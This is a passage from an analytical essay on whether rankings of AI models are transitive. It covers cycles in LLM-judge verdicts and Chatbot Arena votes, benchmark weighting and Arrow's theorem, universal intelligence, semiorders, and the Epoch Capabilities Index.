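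They then examined four groups of three models, chosen for large or small gaps in ability between neighbours. The table gives the share of instructions on which the three verdicts were intransitive, first by the main measure and then without the tie rule.

| Gaps between the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, main measure | GPT-4-Turbo, no tie rule | GPT-3.5-Turbo, main measure | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no tie rule |
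|---|---|---|---|---|
| both large | 4.0% | 0.25% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| large, then small | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.25% |
| small, then large | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| both small | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

The main measure, which ranges from 4% to 8.5% for GPT-4-Turbo and from 21% to 23% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, counts inconsistent ties as well as cycles, as when A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C. A judge that can't detect small differences will produce such ties without contradicting itself. A kitchen scale that ignores differences under a gram would treat 100.0 grams as equal to 100.6, and 100.6 as equal to 101.2, but not 100.0 as equal to 101.2. Without the tie rule, nearly all the remaining cases are true cycles, and these never exceed 3% of instructions for either judge, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce.

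The stricter count also changes the comparison between the judges. Xu and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, is more intransitive than GPT-4-Turbo, but it produced no more true cycles. Position bias affected at least one of its three verdicts on more than 96% of instructions. Averaging over the two answer orders cancelled most of this bias and left near-ties, which the main measure counted toward the judge's intransitivity. Xu and colleagues suspect that the small remaining preferences came from other fixed biases, such as favoring longer answers. A fixed bias of that kind ranks answers consistently, so it doesn't create cycles.

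For GPT-4-Turbo, position bias also accounts for most of the intransitivity. In the group with two small gaps, 217 instructions had three verdicts that all stayed the same when the answers were swapped, and only one of these instructions was intransitive, compared with 67 of the other 588. Xu and colleagues cite the intransitive cases that remain after swapping as evidence that the judge's own reasoning is partly intransitive, but a single instruction in this group is weak evidence. They also tried to reduce intransitivity by changing the prompt. A checklist of criteria lowered the number of intransitive instructions only from 68 to 64. Asking the judge to reason step by step made its verdicts more stable under swapping but raised the number to 153.

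Xu and colleagues found no cycle among the 20 models when they averaged the verdicts over all instructions. A cycle appeared when they used only one call per comparison, in a random order: Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat. It disappeared when they swapped the orders and repeated the calls, so it was probably a product of the measurement.

The rankings were still unstable. Xu and colleagues made 20 rankings, using each model in turn as the baseline, and only 20% of the models held the same rank in all of them. On average, two rankings agreed on 61% of positions. Rankings can differ like this even without a cycle, because ranking models by their results against one opponent requires strong stochastic transitivity, which is a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. Sampling error probably also contributes, since a few changed verdicts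 can reverse the order of models that are close in ability.

Under soft intransitivity, the measured gap between two models can depend on the baseline. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were even, with a win rate of 0.50, and GPT-4o won 0.68 of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. If a single number described each model's strength, GPT-4-Turbo would also have won 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 0.72. The two GPT models therefore tie when GPT-4-Turbo is the baseline, but GPT-4-Turbo leads by four percentage points when Claude 3 Opus is. The discrepancy is 0.19 in log-odds, which on 805 instructions is only about one and a half standard errors if each instruction counts as one independent vote for each pair.

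A round-robin with a Bradley-Terry fit avoids dependence on one baseline. In a field of 20 models, a model that does unusually well against one opponent gains little, because it also faces 18 others. Xu and colleagues found that switching from a single baseline to a round-robin raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 81.4% to 85.4%, or from 95.0% to 96.4% after adjusting for answer length. Some of this gain may come from having more comparisons. The method averages out any circulation instead of revealing it, and it requires 190 pairings for 20 models. Xu and colleagues also designed a tournament that needs fewer comparisons, in which each new model meets only opponents close to its own estimated strength, about five in a field of 20. Its rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as the round-robin's did.

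### Judges of 2025 and 2026

Both judges are now old. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and GPT-3.5-Turbo was already outdated at the time of the experiment. Researchers have since tested many newer judges but counted different things, and the published rates of intransitivity range from zero to 68%.

The lowest rates come from studies that swap the order and look only for true cycles. Brocai and Becker tested six judges, including GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, on two collections of 200 texts that teachers or other human raters had already assessed. Every judge had a true cycle rate of 0.0% on both collections, though between 3.6% and 29.3% of triples contained inconsistent ties. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* used four summaries of each of 200 articles and kept only the triples in which all three verdicts stayed the same after the swap. At most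 1.7% of those were cyclic, and half of the tests found no cycles. These low rates partly reflect the method, because discarding verdicts that flip also discards the close contests in which cycles are most likely.

Other studies report more cycles. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found average rates of 0.8% to 4.1% for four judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of human preferences between long answers, reports 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These last three rates are higher than they would otherwise be because the paper excludes some consistent triples as untestable, such as those in which B beats both A and C.

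Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the 68% figure for Qwen2.5-Max in *ELSPR*. For each question, they drew a network of seven answers, with an arrow for each verdict and a two-way link for each tie. The 68% is the share of answers that belong to a group of three or more in which every answer can be reached from every other by following the arrows and links, excluding groups in which every pair ties. A few ties can join most of the seven answers into one such group, so the figure is not a rate of cycles and cannot be compared with those from Xu and colleagues.

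Yu and colleagues also tried to reduce inconsistency by filtering the judge's training data. Within each group, they ranked the answers by number of wins and removed the verdicts that contradicted this ranking, which left about 80% of the data. A small judge trained on the filtered verdicts scored 50.5% on their measure of inconsistency, compared with 64.3% for one trained on all the verdicts. Removing a random 20% had no such effect. However, filtering made the judge only slightly more accurate, raising its agreement with human verdicts from 66.5% to 67.1%.

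Brocai and Becker found a similar gap between consistency and accuracy. Gemma-3-4B, the least consistent judge on both collections, kept its verdict after a swap in only 22% of pairs in the first collection. Yet its ranking of those texts matched the human ranking about as well as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which kept its verdict in 78% of pairs. Most flips occur between texts of similar quality, where a wrong verdict barely changes the ranking. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, kept its verdict in 66% of the quarter of pairs closest in quality and 96% of the quarter furthest apart.

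That defence fails when all the answers are close, as they are when developers compare several answers from one model during training. Feng and colleagues wrote a test for this case, with 650 questions and six Gemini-2.5-Flash answers to each. The best judges, GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of these hard cases. When a judge first wrote its own criteria for the question, flipped verdicts fell by 16.1%, and the number of verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent order fell by 11.0%. This supports the idea that a shifting criterion causes part of the problem. Writing criteria helped more than the checklists Xu and colleagues tried, but most of the inconsistency remained.

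### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, ranks even models that were never compared directly, based on their results against other models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that the Arena's Bradley-Terry fit assumes that the results are transitive and that the votes are an unbiased sample.

Xing measured how far the votes depart from transitivity. The data began as 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing removed ties and pairs with few votes, leaving 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. The circulating part made up 4.2% of the squared log-odds, compared with 92% in the earlier example of A, B and C. Some circulation would appear by chance even if a single rating per model determined the true odds for every pair, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from a fitted Bradley-Terry model. The circulating part averaged 2.5% across the simulations and reached 4.2% in fewer than one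 in a hundred.

The excess is therefore probably real but small, and it doesn't establish a hard cycle. It also depends on how ties are treated, since counting them as half wins weakened the result to p = 0.06. The test left out most of the 496 possible pairs among the 32 models. The circulating share was highest for programming prompts, at 8.1% against an expected 4.5%, and Xing found no excess for mathematics. However, each topic had too few votes for firm conclusions.

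Xing proposes limited attention as a cause. Two answers may split the vote evenly because they are equally good, or because readers miss something that makes one much worse, such as a subtle error in a program. If readers notice differences more easily in some pairs than in others, the log-odds will not add up along a chain of comparisons. Bakshi and colleagues point out that this account predicts less decisive votes between models that are hard to tell apart, but they found the opposite. In their data, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as the Bradley-Terry model predicts between two versions of one model, 1.26 times as large between different sizes of one model, and 1.12 times as large between other models from the same developer. For example, yi-large-preview won 65% of 229 votes against yi-large, while Bradley-Terry predicted 55%.

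Neither mechanism can produce a hard cycle on its own. Each multiplies a model's lead by a positive factor that varies from pair to pair, so the better model remains the favourite in every pair. A hard cycle requires something that reverses a lead, such as a different mix of voters or prompts.

Even without cycles, the top places on the leaderboard are fragile when the leading models are nearly tied. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the order. Removing two of 57,477 votes was enough to replace GPT-4-0125-preview with GPT-4-1106-preview in first place, and removing three changed which models were in the top five. The researchers chose the most damaging votes, so losing two votes at random would be very unlikely to have this effect. The two leaders were also versions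 of the same model with nearly equal ratings. In a smaller collection of 3,355 votes, where GPT-4 led Claude-v1, it took 92 removals to change the leader. This sensitivity is not evidence for or against cycles, but it means that a leaderboard's top place can be weak evidence that one model is better than another.

Style affects the ratings too, since voters may prefer longer answers or ones with headings and bullet points. Arena sites adjust for this by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

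log-odds that A beats B = a − b + γ · z

Here z is the difference in style between the two answers, such as how much longer A's answer is, and the site estimates γ from all the votes together. If γ is 0.4 and A's answers are always one unit longer, A will win 60% of its votes against an equally strong B. The plain model would rate A about 70 Elo points higher, while the adjusted model would rate the two as equal. SciArena also limits the influence of style by converting all answers to plain text before anyone votes.

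Adjusting for length can change rankings a lot. In the AlpacaEval data, it raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted leaderboard from 81.4% to 95.0%, a much bigger change than replacing the fixed baseline with a round-robin made. But whether to adjust is a judgment call, because a longer answer may win by containing more useful information. The formula also adds the same bonus for length to every comparison, so it can't represent voters who want long answers to some questions and short ones to others.

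### Redundant prompts and equilibrium ratings

The mix of topics matters as much as style, because an arena rating is an average over the prompts people submit. Suppose a model beats its rival on 300 of 500 prompts, a win rate of 60%. If users then submit 250 more copies of prompts on which it loses, its win rate falls to 300 of 750, or 40%, although neither model has changed.

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, demonstrated this with real answers from 17 models to 500 prompts. Other researchers had selected the prompts to separate strong models, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge. The team then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. By the time they had added 250, its Elo rank had dropped sharply. In a simulation in the same paper, developers who chased Elo ratings produced models that specialised in whichever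 skill the prompts over-represented.

Their alternative extends Nash averaging to a game with three players. The "king" picks a model, the "rebel" picks a model to oppose it, and a third player picks the prompt. The king's payoff depends on how strongly the judge prefers its model's answer, and the rebel's payoff is the reverse. The prompt player gains when the verdict is decisive either way, and so looks for prompts that separate the two models. The rebel gets the worst possible payoff if it picks the same model as the king, to stop the two from settling on one model.

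The researchers look for an equilibrium, a set of choices, possibly random, that no player can improve on alone. A model's rating is how much the king's average payoff would change if the king always picked that model while the other players kept to their equilibrium choices. No rating can be above zero, and the best models score zero. A copy of an existing prompt gives the prompt player no new option, so it doesn't have to change the ratings. In the experiment, the equilibrium rankings stayed the same when 500 redundant prompts were added.

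Achieving this stability requires further choices. Games with more than two players can have many equilibria, and Liu and colleagues found 128 in this one. They selected one using a measure of variety that treats exact copies as a single option. A more common measure would have let copies influence the result again. The ratings also depend on the type of equilibrium. They separate the leading models when the players choose independently, but the top three tie when a shared signal may coordinate their choices.

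The method also has practical drawbacks. A small set of prompts that divide the strongest models has most of the influence on the ranking. The guarantee covers only exact copies, although the rankings changed gradually when the researchers added near-copies. The method requires a comparison of every pair of models on every prompt. With eight verdicts per comparison, 17 models and 500 prompts required 544,000 verdicts. Gemini 1.5 Pro was both the judge and the top-ranked model, and the researchers warn that it may have favoured its own answers.

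A deeper objection is that repetition can be informative. If many people ask for help with spreadsheets, a rating meant to reflect ordinary use should give spreadsheets more weight. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring repeated votes goes against the spirit of voting theory. Their method suits an evaluator who wants to know whether a model has weaknesses that others can expose, regardless of how often users would encounter them.

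### When a cycle reflects the models

An evaluator who finds a cycle in verdicts can find its source by changing one part of the comparison at a time. If the cycle disappears after the evaluator swaps the order of the answers or repeats the calls to the judge, as the cycle with Qwen, Yi and Claude did, it came from the judging process.

If the cycle survives, the next step is to give the same answers to a different judge, because judges agree too rarely to assume that a cycle found by one will hold for others. The best AI judge in the SciArena tests, OpenAI's o3, matched researchers' votes only 65.1% of the time. Feng and colleagues cite rates of agreement between people of 63% and 66% from two other collections. A cycle that appears with only one judge reflects that judge's criterion, even if the judge applies it reliably.

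A cycle that holds across several judges may still come from the mix of prompts, as with the three imaginary models whose order differed from task to task. In that case the models have different strengths, and the cycle is evidence that none is best at everything. Whether those strengths produce a cycle depends on how many prompts of each kind are used.

Splitting the votes by type of voter would be just as useful, but it is harder. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices aren't enough to identify the types of voter in a mixed group, which requires rankings of three or more answers. Chatbot Arena could test whether a cycle comes from disagreement between voters or from inconsistent individuals by asking some visitors to compare all three pairs among three answers to the same prompt. A cycle in one visitor's verdicts would suggest that the visitor is inconsistent.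 If each visitor is consistent and the cycle appears only when their verdicts are pooled, that would suggest they have different priorities.

The absence of a cycle also needs careful interpretation. A judge that always picked the longer answer would give transitive verdicts that fit on a single scale, but that scale would measure length rather than capability.

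## Four meanings of "more capable than"

Even with perfect judges and unlimited votes, the claim that AI system A is more capable than system B can mean at least four things. A might beat B, either in direct contests or on most tasks. It might dominate B, meaning it is at least as good on every task considered and better on at least one. It might have a higher weighted average score. Or it might pass a fixed test that B fails. The choice of meaning hardly matters when one system is far ahead at everything, but it matters a great deal when the systems have different strengths, as the three imaginary models do. On the three tasks, A scored 90, 50 and 70, B scored 70, 90 and 50, and C scored 50, 70 and 90.

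| "More capable than" means | Result for A, B and C | Settles every pair? | Can it cycle? | What the evaluator must choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beats on most tasks | A over B, B over C, C over A | yes, apart from ties | yes | tasks |
| dominates | nothing settled | no | no | tasks |
| has the higher weighted average | depends on the weights | yes, apart from ties | no | tasks and weights |
| passes a test the other fails (80 on task 1) | A over B and C | no | no | test and pass mark |

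Counting the tasks each model wins decides nearly every pair, but A's wins over B and B's wins over C come from different tasks, so they don't determine how A compares with C. For such cases, Gordienko and colleagues suggest reporting the smallest group of models whose members each beat every model outside it. For A, B and C, that group is all three. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public repository for machine learning. Pairwise majorities gave a full ranking on 40 datasets. On another 21, one model beat all the others, although there was no consistent order across all the models. On 18 of the remaining 19, the group was smaller than the full set of models.

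Dominance is always transitive. If A at least matches B on every task, and B at least matches C, then A at least matches C on every task, and A beats C on any task where A beats B or B beats C. However, dominance leaves many pairs of models unranked. If results on different tasks were independent, the chance that one of two models led on every task would be 25% for three tasks and 0.2% for ten. Results on real tasks are correlated, so dominance ranks somewhat more pairs in practice. The three Game Arena rankings agreed on 12 of 28 pairs of models, whereas independent rankings would agree on about seven.

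A fixed test sorts models into only two classes, pass and fail. Transitivity holds trivially, because a model that fails is never ahead of another. The evaluator doesn't have to compare models with each other, and a new model can't change an old one's result. But a pass mark of 80 treats scores of 79 and 20 alike, and the classes depend on which test the evaluator picks. Only B passes if the test requires 80 on task 2, all three models pass if it requires 80 on at least one task, and none pass if it requires 60 on every task.

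### What the weights decide

A weighted average multiplies each score by its task's weight and adds up the results. The weights themselves add up to 1.

| Weights for tasks 1, 2, 3 | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 72 | 70 | 68 | A, B, C |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 68 | 72 | 70 | B, C, A |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 70 | 68 | 72 | C, A, B |

Moving a tenth of the weight from task 1 to task 2 sends A from first place to last. A little algebra shows why. If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights, then

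- A's lead over B is 20 − 60w₂
- B's lead over C is 20 − 60w₃
- C's lead over A is 20 − 60w₁

The order of each pair therefore depends on a single weight. A leads B whenever task 2 has less than a third of the weight. The majority cycle would require all three weights to be below a third, which is impossible because they add up to 1. Every consistent order of the three models is possible with some choice of weights.

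A dominates B exactly when A has the higher average under every set of positive weights. When neither dominates the other, evaluators who only partly agree on the weights can still agree on the order. For example, evaluators who disagree about how to weight tasks 1 and 3 but all give task 2 less than a third of the weight will all rank A above B.

A plain average also weights tasks, even if nobody chose the weights. If every model scores between 88 and 92 on one task and between 20 and 80 on another, the second task will largely decide the models' ranking.

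### Arrow's theorem with tasks as voters

An evaluator might hope to avoid choosing weights by using only the order of the models on each task. Gordienko and colleagues call such a rule ordinal, and call a rule cardinal if it also uses the size of the gaps. Arrow's theorem limits what ordinal rules can do. With tasks in place of voters, and at least three models, its five conditions are:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for any combination of rankings that the tasks might produce.
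- Social ordering: the result is a consistent ranking of all the models, possibly with ties but without cycles.
- Weak Pareto: if every task ranks A above B, so does the result.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of A and B in the result depends only on how each task orders those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no task whose strict preferences always prevail.

No rule meets all five conditions. Counting tasks fails to give a consistent ranking. A common alternative ranks models by their win rate over all opponents and tasks. This produces the same order as averaging their ranks, so it fails independence in the same way. Zhang and Hardt's *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024) gives an example with nine tasks.

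| Tasks | Ranking of three models | Ranking after S joins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 5 to 7 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 8 and 9 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

At first P and Q tie with 10 wins each, and R has 7. When S joins, Q has 19 wins and P has 16 (the paper prints 17, but its rankings give 16). Q now leads because it beats S on all nine tasks and P beats S on only six, although the order of P, Q and R has not changed on any task. Comparing each pair by the number of tasks each one wins would avoid this problem, but here it produces a cycle, since P beats Q on six tasks, Q beats R on seven, and R beats P on five.

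Dominance gives up part of the ordering condition. If an evaluator treats two models as level whenever neither dominates the other, "better" is transitive but "level" is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1969 result by Allan Gibbard on rules that relax the condition in this way and keep the other four. Under any such rule, some group of voters can decide a comparison when they all agree, and each member of the group has a veto. Under dominance, the tasks are the voters and the group includes all of them, so every task has a veto.

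How far the theorem applies to benchmarks depends mainly on its unrestricted domain condition. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that this condition makes no sense for criteria, because a criterion, unlike a person, can't "change its mind" about a fixed set of options. Her objection applies only partly to benchmarks, because evaluators often choose a rule before they know which models it will rank, and Zhang and Hardt's version of the theorem lets the list of models vary.

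But tasks don't produce every possible combination of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues examined 198,702 sets of rankings of language models, treating measures such as accuracy and speed as voters. Pairwise majorities were consistent in 93.65% of the sets, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. They were always consistent when the voters were three measures of accuracy, and 80.84% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. The theorem rules out a guarantee for ordinal rules, but it doesn't determine how often they will fail.

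Rules that use scores can escape the theorem if the scores are comparable across tasks. The economist Amartya Sen showed that the rule must be able to compare one voter's strength of preference with another's, and that knowing each voter's strength of preference separately is not enough. For benchmarks, this means deciding whether 20 points on task 1 are worth as much as 20 points on task 2. Both may be percentages, but as Zhang and Hardt point out, points can be easier to gain on one task than on another, and an average counts them equally. Weights act as exchange rates between tasks, so with weights of 0.4 and 0.3, three points on task 1 are worth four on task 2.

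Grades such as "good" and "poor" also avoid the problem if they mean the same thing on every task. An evaluator can then rank models by their median grade, a method that meets all five conditions once they are restated for grades. Under this method A, B and C tie, each with a median of 70.

### Diverse benchmarks are less stable

Zhang and Hardt also measured how easily irrelevant changes can reorder real leaderboards. They gave each benchmark a diversity score, which is 0 if all its tasks rank the models identically and close to 1 if the rankings look random.

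For seven benchmarks that average scores, the irrelevant change was to replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones. If a share α of the answers survives, a model's score s becomes

αs + (1 − α)p

where p is the score expected on the randomised answers. The models stay in the same order on that task, but the gaps between them shrink by the factor α. The noise is therefore equivalent to cutting the task's weight. Zhang and Hardt searched for the mix of noise levels that would change the final ranking most. In OpenLLM, a six-task leaderboard with a diversity score of 0.82, they could reverse 54% of all pairs of models. In GLUE, a set of nine similar language tasks with a diversity score of 0.16, they could reverse 11%. Across the benchmarks, the correlation between diversity and the share of reversed pairs was 0.96.

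For eleven benchmarks that rank models by win rate, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for the weaker models whose addition would change the order most. The correlation with diversity was lower, at 0.61, possibly because some scores were missing. But in more than half of these benchmarks, at least one model moved by half the length of the list or more.

These are worst cases, because the search could randomise up to 99% of a task's answers, which nearly removes the task. When it had to keep at least half the answers, the share of reversed pairs in OpenLLM fell from 54% to 13%. The comparison also includes artificial benchmarks with identical or random tasks, which probably strengthens the correlation. Still, some trade-off is unavoidable, because adding different tasks gives a broader picture of capability but makes the ranking depend more on their weights. If all tasks rank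 the models the same way, changing the weights can't change the order, but any one of the tasks would give the same ranking.

### One weighting for every possible task

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a set of weights meant to favour no particular culture or species. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything computable that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, where the rewards add up to at most 1. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

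Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all such environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on their measure, because chess is one environment with a small weight. It scores lower than a crude program that only tracks which actions have led to reward.

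The measure gives each agent one number, so it orders all agents without cycles. Nobody can compute it exactly, but the more serious objections concern the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments that can be described in 100 bits or fewer, although almost all environments need more.

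The weights also depend on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Choosing this machine is like choosing a programming language, since a task that takes a short program in one language may take a long one in another. Switching machines changes K by at most the length of a translation program, but even a 20-bit translation program can change a weight by a factor of up to about a million, which is enough to reverse the order of two agents. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this, but expected the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents if the reference machines were simple.

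Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove how large the effect can be. They consider AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. An environment can be defined that gives no reward forever if an agent starts with the action AIXI would choose, and the maximum reward forever if it starts with any other. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. By a similar construction, an agent that does nothing can come arbitrarily close to the top score.

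Machines like these are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say that a natural choice of machine should exclude the ones behind their main results. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Using universal intelligence therefore means choosing a machine instead of choosing weights, without a proof that any one machine is the correct choice.

Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another if all computable environments count as tasks. For any two agents that act differently, some environment leads both to a situation where their actions differ and then rewards only one of them. Dominance can therefore settle comparisons only on a limited list of tasks, which someone has to choose.

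### Incomparable is not equal

Two systems are incomparable if neither dominates the other and they are not equal on every task. Treating such a pair as tied is a mistake, as the small-improvement argument shows. Philosophers developed this argument for choices between very different goods, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Suppose neither career is better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. That seems wrong, so the original careers were not equally good.

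The same test works on models. If each of A's scores rises by one point, to 91, 51 and 71, the improved model dominates A but not B, which is still 39 points ahead on task 2. A and B are therefore not equal in the sense of dominance. They are equal by the equally weighted average, and the improved model beats B by 71 to 70. The difference matters because any model more capable than A must also be more capable than B if A and B are equally capable, but not if they are incomparable.

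Philosophers disagree about what the argument proves. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, Chang (2013) describes items as incommensurable when they "lack a common measure". In *The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002), she argues that two such items may still be comparable through a fourth relation, being "on a par". She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo by imagining a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the last, and ending with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. In her view, a small difference in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart, who is comparable with the worst sculptor, must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

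Dominance violates Chang's principle. B dominates a model that scores 70, 50 and 50, but not one that scores 71, 50 and 50. The second model's one-point lead on task 1 prevents B from dominating it, even though B is 40 points ahead on task 2. Most people would still call B more capable, so dominance is stricter than the ordinary meaning of "more capable than".

John Broome and others reply that apparent incommensurability is only vagueness. On their view, one option is better or the two are equal, but "better" is too imprecise to settle which. This fits benchmarks well, since any exact choice of weights ranks A and B or ties them, but "more capable" may not fully specify the weights. In practice, the parity and vagueness views both imply that a rule using the phrase should state the tasks and how to weigh them.

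### Why "about equal" is not transitive

Evaluators often call two models "about equal" when their scores differ by less than some margin. In 1956 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce introduced semiorders to describe such judgments. In a semiorder, each item has a score, and one item is better than another only if its score is higher by more than a fixed margin. "Better" is transitive, because two leads larger than the margin add up to an even larger lead. "About equal" is not transitive. With a margin of 3 points, models that score 70, 72, 74 and 76 are each about equal to the next, but the last is better than the first. Ten successive releases could each gain 2 points, and so be about equal to the one before, yet gain 20 points in total.

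Statistical tests create the same problem, because a difference is significant only if it exceeds some margin. Adding test questions would shrink the margin but would not make "not significantly different" transitive.

Semiorders can also distinguish near-equality from incomparability. Suppose three models score 80, 70 and 60 on both of two tasks, and a fourth scores 90 on one and 50 on the other. The fourth model is incomparable with all three. It can't be roughly equal to all three, because no single score is within 3 points of both 80 and 60. So if a model seems level with two others, one much stronger than the other, an evaluator should suspect that the models have different strengths, not just that the measurements are imprecise.

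Combining a margin with dominance can bring cycles back. Suppose that, to allow for noisy scores, a rule counts one model as more capable than another if it is more than 3 points ahead on at least one task and no more than 3 points behind on any. Under this rule, three closely matched models can form a cycle, with A more capable than B, B more capable than C, and C more capable than A.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
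|---|---|---|---|
| Model U | 74 | 72 | 70 |
| Model V | 70 | 74 | 72 |
| Model W | 72 | 70 | 74 |

U is 4 points ahead of V on task 1 and only 2 points behind on each of the other two, so U counts as more capable than V. In the same way, V counts as more capable than W, and W as more capable than U. This cycle arises because small losses don't count under the rule, but they can add up across comparisons. A rule that requires a lead of more than 3 points on some task but allows no losses is transitive.

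## How far one index orders current models

The three imaginary models have no order until someone chooses the weights, because each is strong where another is weak. Real language models differ less in their strengths. A model that scores well on mathematics usually scores well on programming and science too, so the choice of weights matters less. The case for ordering current models by a capability index, a single number computed from many benchmark scores, therefore depends on how strongly their scores on different benchmarks correlate.

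### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the AI-progress research organisation Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its method, developed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is based partly on item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who sat different exams. A plain average would not work because most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks, and a score of 80% means more on a hard benchmark than on an easy one.

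In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a benchmark as the opponent and a slope added. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast scores rise with capability around that point.

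For example, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. On WeirdML, 0.08 × 4.6 is 0.37, which gives an expected score of 59%. On ARC-AGI, 0.21 × 4.6 is 0.97, which gives 72%. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

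Epoch AI estimates model capabilities and benchmark difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores. Models that have taken several benchmarks put those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 73% on the first and 27% on the second. The model is then 10 points above the first benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the second's, so the second benchmark is 20 points harder. A model that scores 50% on the first is therefore 20 points below a model that scores 50% on the second, even if they have never taken the same test. Bradley-Terry ratings compare players through shared opponents in the same way, and both methods assume that one number is enough to describe each model or player.

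The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Epoch AI fits all the scores together and acknowledges that new data can therefore shift a model's score even if its own results have not changed. Two closely matched models could then swap places when a third is added, as can also happen when an evaluator ranks models by their average rank.

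Since every slope is positive, the formula gives the model with the higher ECI a higher expected score on every benchmark. It treats any result where the lower-ECI model scores higher as noise, whether the cause is luck or a real strength in one kind of task.

### Factor analyses of benchmark scores

Factor analysis measures how much a single number leaves out. It estimates a few hidden quantities that would explain why scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variance in scores across models. In human intelligence tests, the first factor or component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance.

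Early studies found different numbers of factors underlying language models' performance. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, 2023) found three, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, 2023) found one general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports that Ruan and colleagues' 2024 work on "observational scaling laws" described performance with several principal components. Its own analysis of a leaderboard supported a single general factor, although some pairs of benchmarks remained related after accounting for that factor.

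*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) also report a dominant first factor.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, 31% and 17% for three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% for one factor, as Krakauer reports it |
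| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% for one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% for one component |

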